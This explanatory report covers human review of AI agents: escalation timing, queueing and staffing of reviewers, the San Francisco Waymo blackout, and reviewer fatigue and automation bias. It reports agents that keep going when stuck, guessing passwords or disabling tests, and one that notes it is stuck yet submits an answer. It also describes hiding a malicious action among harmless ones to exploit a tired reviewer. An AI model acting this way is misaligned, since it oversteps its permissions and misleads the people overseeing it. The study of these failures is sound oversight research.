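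The remedy depends on who governs the agents. One organisation can monitor all its own agents together, and organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules and records. Reid and colleagues note that the open internet has no central authority to do either. Their report is an analytical framework and does not measure how often such failures happen.

### When agents ask for help

An agent can discover problems that a filter cannot detect from the agent's actions. For example, a database query may look harmless even though nobody has told the agent what the user means by an "overcrowded" school. The deferral rule favours asking the user in this case, because the agent can only guess and the user knows the answer.

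*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing of escalation as a stopping problem. As the agent works, it updates an estimate of its chance of success, and it hands the task over once the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from handing over. Shaikh's agent hands the task to a stronger model, but the same calculation applies to handing it to a person. How well the method works depends mainly on how accurate the agent's estimates are, and confident but wrong estimates do the most damage.

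Different models also escalate at very different levels of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate each prediction was likely to be, then worked out the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That accuracy was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same developer. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore get more or fewer escalations without changing any setting.

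Training can at least partly correct this. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, a small model made almost every choice correctly, even for a kind of decision not included in the training. But the prompt still supplied the likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. It had learned to apply a threshold, which is easier than estimating when it is likely to be wrong.

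In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice what they don't know. They removed essential information from 300 programming and database tasks and let the agents ask a simulated person for it. Most of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask.

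The scoring makes this drop look especially steep, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass and the average task had nearly four. Even an agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap would find all four in only 41% of tasks. But on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14%.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually missed the gap and continued with a false assumption. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

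### Agents that carry on when stuck

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied what agents do when they can't continue without outside help, such as when they must repair a file they have no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs, the agents gathered enough evidence to establish that they were stuck, usually within the first ten steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

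The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after that evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Before they had the tool, the agents could already end a run by reporting that their work was unverified, so being unable to stop was not why they had persisted. The tool also caused agents to give up too soon in ten runs, where they handed over a fault that would have cleared if they had kept trying.

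One model used the tool in fewer than 20% of the runs where it needed help. In a separate test, a simple program detected signs that the model was stuck and reminded it to review its options, which raised its escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. An outside check like this is useful because an agent will not escalate a problem that it fails to recognise or has a reason to hide.

In everyday use, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, according to Anthropic's study of autonomy. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked, but interruptions don't capture every such case because users can interrupt only when they notice something wrong. Experienced users rely more on automatic approval than new users do, but they also interrupt Claude Code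 more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many of them are still watching.

A person also needs enough information to act on what the agent escalates. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade 3,149 of the agents' requests for help, and it judged 74.1% to contain enough information. Nearly all the requests explained the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. The person who receives such a request has to reconstruct the missing part from the log while other cases wait.

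## Queues, speed and sudden bursts of escalations

How long an escalated case waits depends on how many others arrive, how long each takes to review and how many reviewers there are. According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, waits stay short while reviewers have time to spare, then lengthen very quickly as that spare time runs out.

### Why waits suddenly lengthen

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that reach the queue in an hour. The service time is how long a reviewer spends on one case, and the service rate, μ, is the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour. A team of c reviewers can finish cμ cases an hour. Utilisation, ρ, is λ/(cμ), the share of the reviewers' time that the cases take up.

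The standard model is called M/M/c. The first M, for "memoryless", means that cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The second means that the time a reviewer has already spent on a case gives no clue to how much longer it will take. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, applies this model to escalations. The mean wait before a review begins is:

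W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here P is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. If a stands for λ/μ, then:

P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = aᶜ ÷ (c! × (1 − ρ))

Suppose three reviewers take an average of four minutes a case, so that together they can finish 45 cases an hour. If 30 arrive each hour, a is 2, B is 4 and P is 4/(1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 4/9. The mean wait is 4/9 ÷ 15 hours, or 1.8 minutes. Other arrival rates give very different results:

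| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 18% | 0.4 minutes |
| 30 | 67% | 44% | 1.8 minutes |
| 40 | 89% | 80% | 9.6 minutes |
| 44 | 98% | 96% | 57 minutes |
| 50 | 111% | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 50 cases an hour, five more arrive each hour than the reviewers can finish, so about 40 are left after an eight-hour shift. At 30 an hour, the reviewers are idle a third of the time. A manager who sees this idle time as waste and raises the load to 40 an hour would make the mean wait about five times as long.

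The filter's threshold therefore affects waiting times as well as the reviewer's workload. Turan's cost table weighted every needless escalation equally, but in a busy queue each one also delays the cases behind it. Besanson concludes that setting an escalation rule sensibly requires deciding how many people will review the cases. Reducing arrivals can help as much as hiring. At 40 cases an hour, a fourth reviewer would cut the mean wait from 9.6 minutes to 1.1, while halving the arrivals would cut it to 0.4. Besanson suggests that agents that take the rules into account when planning will attempt fewer forbidden actions, and so send fewer cases to reviewers.

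The model also assumes that cases keep arriving however long the queue gets. But an agent that stops to wait for permission makes no further requests, so the backlog can't exceed the number of agents, and the delay leaves agents idle. When a monitor flags completed actions instead, the agents keep working, so the backlog has no such limit.

### Fitting the wait into the reversibility window

Besanson requires every escalation rule to include a reversibility window, and requires the system to deny the action if nobody decides on it in time. In one example, an agent proposes a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a procurement manager decides, and refuses it if no decision comes. If the system approved unanswered orders instead, they would go through without human review whenever the reviewers were busiest.

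Besanson calls escalation ineffective when the mean wait exceeds the window. But a mean wait inside the window isn't enough either. In the M/M/c model, if reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the probability that a case waits longer than a time t is:

P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

At 40 cases an hour, the mean wait is 9.6 minutes, just within a ten-minute window, but 35% of cases would wait longer than ten minutes before anyone opened them. Including review time, about half would miss the window. Even at 30 cases an hour, 17% would miss it. A designer should therefore set a limit on the share of cases that miss the window and choose the staffing to meet it.

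These percentages assume that late cases stay in the queue. If the system denies and removes them instead, the backlog at 50 cases an hour stops growing, but only because the system denies at least five requests an hour without a human decision. If agents resubmit those requests, the arrival rate rises further.

Besanson's alternatives are to add reviewers, block the whole class of actions, or escalate earlier. Escalating earlier leaves more time for each case, but a tighter rule also escalates more cases, which can lengthen the wait by more than the time gained.

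Denial is a safe default only where doing nothing is safe. Refusing a purchase order usually causes some delay, but refusing a request to disconnect a hacked server may let the damage spread. For a vehicle in traffic, the default has to be an action. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks may ask a remote specialist for advice, but each must stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

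### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to spend on the robot. A robot that can work alone for 56 minutes and then needs four minutes of help has a fan-out of 15.

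Measured values for robots have been modest. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the researchers expected this number to depend heavily on the task. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), each inspection drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average, for between 5 and 51 seconds, which implies a limit of around ten drones per operator.

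Fan-out is the number of robots that would keep the operator busy all the time. At that 100% utilisation, the M/M/c wait has no limit, so a workable number is lower. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long each one waits.

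Economists reached a similar formula by studying firms. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, survey models in which workers handle routine problems and refer the rest to experts, whose time is the scarce resource. In the basic model, which Luis Garicano published in 2000, the number of workers one expert can support is the span of control:

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F(z)))

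F(z) is the share of problems that a worker with knowledge z can solve, so 1 − F(z) is the share that goes to the expert. The expert spends time h on each of these, measured as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. While n workers each work on one problem, the expert spends n × h × (1 − F(z)) on their referrals. The formula comes from setting this equal to all the time the expert has in that period.

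Suppose an agent does one task an hour and escalates 10% of them, and each review takes four minutes. Then h is 1/15 and n is 150. Fan-out gives the same answer, because each agent sends a case every 600 minutes, and 600 divided by 4 is 150. It would take 300 such agents to produce the 30 cases an hour in the queueing example. Adding another 100 agents would raise the mean wait from 1.8 minutes to 9.6, even though, by the formula, three reviewers can handle 450 agents.

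As agents improve, the span can move either way:

| Change | Minutes per task | Share escalated | Minutes per review | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10% | 4 | 150 |
| Agents settle more cases | 60 | 5% | 4 | 300 |
| Agents settle more cases, and the rest are harder | 60 | 5% | 12 | 100 |
| Agents work ten times as fast | 6 | 10% | 4 | 15 |

The third row is a real possibility, because agents are likely to learn the easy exceptions first and leave people with the difficult ones. The last row shows the effect of speed alone, since agents that are equally reliable but ten times as fast produce ten times as many exceptions an hour. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which lets the firm adjust how much its workers know, also finds that the best span can first fall and then rise as AI automates more of their work.

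Neither formula accounts for whether the person can solve the cases that arrive. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models one person taking referrals from many machines. In the model, this arrangement changes which problems the person handles but not how many, so it creates value only if the person is more likely to solve the problems the machines can't solve than to solve a typical problem. A reviewer overseeing 1,500 agents adds little if people find the escalated cases as hard as the agents do.

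Supervision can also take time beyond handling escalations. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated software teams in which every supervised agent took up some of the developers' monitoring time, so the developers' hours limited how many agents a team could use. More capable agents needed less supervision, but in the cheapest teams with the most capable and least expensive agents, developers spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs.

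### Load that compounds

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that hiring alone can't keep up with AI output in some institutions. Naito multiplies the number of items that need review by the time each one takes to get the total load. If this load grows by a fixed percentage every year while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity, the load overtakes capacity at the time t when:

(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + at)

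Here g is the yearly growth of the load, s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a fraction of the initial capacity. The left side grows exponentially while the right side grows linearly, so the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial surplus.

A team of three reviewers that receives 30 cases an hour has 50% more capacity than it needs. If the load grows by 30% a year and no one is hired, it exceeds the team's capacity after about a year and a half. Hiring one more reviewer every year extends that to about five and a half years. Naito calculates that, at the same growth rate, doubling capacity at the outset delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works much better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

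Reviewers under strain may spend less time on each case instead of letting the queue grow, so a manager who watches only the backlog may miss the problem. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito limits the argument to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and has not calibrated the model against data. One such institution, the Japan Patent Office, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A company that supervises its own agents has more control, because it chooses how many to run. Its review load compounds only if the number of agents grows faster than the review time per agent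 falls. Hiring need not be linear either, and review capacity will keep up if it grows by the same percentage as the load.

### When one cause hits every agent

The M/M/c model assumes that agents run into trouble independently of one another. If an average of 30 independent cases arrive per hour, 60 or more will arrive in about one hour in a million, or less than once a century. An operator who trusted this calculation would see no need to prepare for such an hour.

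But agents often run on the same model and rely on the same outside services. Suppose a supplier's database fails, and 100 of the 300 agents in the example escalate at once. Industrial operators call such a burst an alarm flood. The usual 30 cases an hour keep coming, so the reviewers can clear only 15 of the extra cases an hour, and the backlog takes nearly seven hours to clear. Their utilisation over a 24-hour day would still be only 76%. To get through the 100 cases within ten minutes, the company would need about 40 reviewers, who would have almost nothing to do on other days.

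When 100 cases share a cause, a single decision may settle them all, but only if a person or program looks across the queue and identifies that cause. A reviewer who opens one case at a time may answer dozens before noticing it. The event that caused the escalations can also make staff unavailable or disrupt the communications needed to respond.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the roads. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created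 a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

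Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, since far fewer cars were there.

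The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent long periods on hold. The surge had therefore also blocked the hotline queue, through which the city could have told Waymo which cars to move first.

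Outsiders still can't tell how overloaded the assistants were. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released both three weeks later. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, disclosed that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But calculating their utilisation also requires knowing how often requests arrive and how long each takes to handle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies with self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

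A rough calculation suggests that an average shortage of assistants was not the whole explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for 70 people. Spread evenly from noon to 11 pm, it would have filled less than 8% of their time. The number on duty in December may have been different, and the assistants also served other cities. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that a request can go only to an assistant certified for that type of question, so the number available for a given request may have been much smaller than 70. Peak demand matters far more than the average here, and Waymo has not published it.

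The failure may also have had other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout hit mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals, which could have slowed communication with the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. Smith also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival would then waste effort on cars that were still blocked.

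Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in comments to Fortune, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. There had been little warning during the quiet afternoon, as expected, because waits in a queue lengthen sharply only near full utilisation.

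Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars that meet dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". SFCTA adds that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising operational problems, but that Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

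Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate answers with one, which is the right remedy for a burst with a single cause. It does so by removing the human check when conditions are unusual. Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution early in its deployment, and the cars may now cross safely without it. But it has not published how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the check provided. The setting also covers only blackouts. An earthquake could block roads and damage bridges as well as darken the signals, and the cars would then send different questions, all at the same time.

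## How reviewers judge under repeated requests

A reviewer can misjudge a case even when it arrives in time. Most permission prompts concern harmless actions and look similar, so someone who has approved the last forty has little reason to expect the next to be different. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed, starting with people who watched radar screens.

### Long watches and rare targets

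In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had people look or listen for occasional signals during long laboratory sessions. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

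Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, a reviewer's sensitivity is their ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and their criterion is how much suspicion they need before they refuse. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(share of dangerous cases refused) − z(share of harmless cases refused)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who refuses half the dangerous cases and 16% of the harmless ones has a d′ of about 1. One 1963 study found that watchers' criterion became stricter over time, and another from the same year found that their sensitivity fell. Watchers may also stop looking for a while, which Klein and Feltmate say is hard to distinguish from a mixture of changes in criterion and sensitivity. The cause affects the remedy, since an interruption may be enough for a reviewer who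 has stopped looking, but not for one who can't tell the cases apart.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

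A filter raises the share of dangerous actions among those a reviewer sees, but that share usually stays low. In the earlier example, the filter flagged about 408 actions a day, eight of them dangerous, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time. If the reviewer missed dangerous actions as often as Wolfe's searchers missed their rarest targets, two or three of the eight would go ahead. Reading a command is different from searching an image, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

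### Habit and deference

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit, and doctors override hospital alerts in much the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, which spares people from answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

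In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Even a fresh and careful reviewer could miss the danger without opening the script. Because Zhong and colleagues collected reports of failures, their figures can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Exception-based oversight encourages omission errors because people may take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety.

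Experts defer to agents too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour at a judgement call, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Judgement calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But because the recommendation was chosen at random, the analysts' agreement is little evidence of its merits.

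Reviewers may not notice that their checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Participants readily identified agent code that visibly failed its checks, but they often missed defects that passed them. They remained highly confident when they missed these defects, in some cases after running only generic checks that did not expose the fault. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they are reviewing.

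### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) measured how well people catch dangerous commands among ordinary permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

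The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks actions in place of a person, caught 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed.

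Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. Habituation or fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but neither explains why they missed about 83% of the commands near the start. Some testers may not have read the prompt, understood the command or expected any danger.

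Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. The false-alarm rate matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

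Anthropic was also studying its own product, and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. It supported the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This suggests the problem extends beyond paid testers. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

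People did much better in a smaller experiment where danger was more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who reviewed each action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. This fits the research on rare targets, although the two studies also differed in their tasks, participants and kinds of danger.

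### What approval rates reveal

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence because the right answer was known.

Users are evidently willing to refuse an agent, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a permission request may show only a line of code. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger.

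According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with its permission checks bypassed or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed. Any measure of how carefully people answer prompts leaves out the requests they no longer see.

Approvals can also be misleading training data for the filter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their permission decisions. A filter that learned from a tired reviewer's approvals would escalate fewer such actions, including any dangerous ones the reviewer had approved without checking carefully.

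### Seven months of code review

Approval also becomes more common over longer periods. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. Over seven months, they wrote 11,429 reviews. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record:

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
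|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Share asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Time to review increased, but it includes the time a change spent waiting, so the increase does not necessarily mean that reviewers took greater care. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had more work queued up and spent less time actively inspecting each change.

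The reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good, or a growing backlog might have pushed them towards approval. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. However, this is weak evidence against the other explanations, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and someone who approves a change usually has fewer objections to write down.

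A comparison with code written by people is more informative. In the same projects, the approval rate for people's code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Smaller changes do not explain the rise either, because the typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. But the agents' developers updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. Separating justified trust from habituation would require counting the defects in the approved code.

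### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers become less reliable with every request, escalating more cases could make a system less safe. Turan simulated this possibility with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many actions have already been escalated:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the action's position in the reviewer's workload, and C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

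Turan applied this formula to the same 125 hard actions used to test the filter. Of these, 83 needed either approval or blocking, and the simulation counted them all as dangerous. Such an action could go ahead because the filter let it through or because the tired reviewer approved it. In every case, the safest policy was to escalate fewer than all the actions:

| Reviews before tiring | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead if all are escalated |
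|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan describes the result as an inverted U, because safety first rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases. An unnecessary escalation moves every later case one place further along in the sequence, which lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points on each case in the declining part of the formula. If 20 dangerous actions follow in that part, the reviewer catches 0.4 fewer of them on average. In Turan's cost calculation, which assumed that the reviewer decided escalated cases correctly, the same filter performed best when it escalated almost everything.

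This simulation assumes that reviewers tire. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to measurements of people, and says that the inverted U follows from it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. The formula also leaves out recovery, although Mackworth found that a break could restore performance. If real reviewers tire slowly or recover quickly, escalating everything might still be safest.

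Under the same assumptions, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If C is 25 and the filter escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the filter escalates only 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has sent about 100. The lower rate delays the attack but does not prevent it, because the chance of success reaches 80% under either filter by about 250 harmless actions.

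### Laws that rely on human review

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment algorithms, but typically for the worse, detaining people whom the algorithms recommended releasing.

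On this view, a legal requirement for human review can do harm even when everyone obeys it. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, so the system attracts less scrutiny than it should. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. Green would instead require government agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

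Green also doubts that training can solve the problem. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. This argument applies less well to some decisions about AI agents, because a user who writes worse code than the agent may still know better which files are private or what the task was meant to achieve. It applies more strongly when the reviewer has to judge specialised work that the agent does better.

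Training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, according to Green. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. Training certificates therefore can't show an organisation whether its reviewers catch errors, but a test with planted cases would.

### Changing the task

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these experiments tested poorly designed tasks. Green accepts that better design might help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. There is also some evidence about changing each of three other things: interfaces, the mix of cases and working hours.

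The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether reviewers decide better when the screen shows the consequence of an action. Their screen repeats the user's original restriction, shows exactly what the agent is about to do and states the combined effect of this step and earlier ones. In the earlier invoice example, it would state that the attachment was built from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It does not say whether this breaks the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge six safe requests and six unsafe ones:

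| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with more information refused slightly more safe requests, but they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. When the answers for each interface are pooled, d′, which measures this ability, is 1.26 with the short description, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the consequence screen. Most of the gain came from providing the facts, and the further gain from organising them could be due to chance. The consequence screen was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps.

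The consequence screen also slowed reviewers. At the median speeds, a reviewer could make about 220 decisions an hour with the short description but only 108 with the screen. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the results are a poor guide to work in which nearly all requests are safe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk in such work. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias.

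Planted cases can make dangerous ones seem less rare to reviewers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these targets when the session included 50 extra displays, all or half of which contained a T, with feedback after each answer. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

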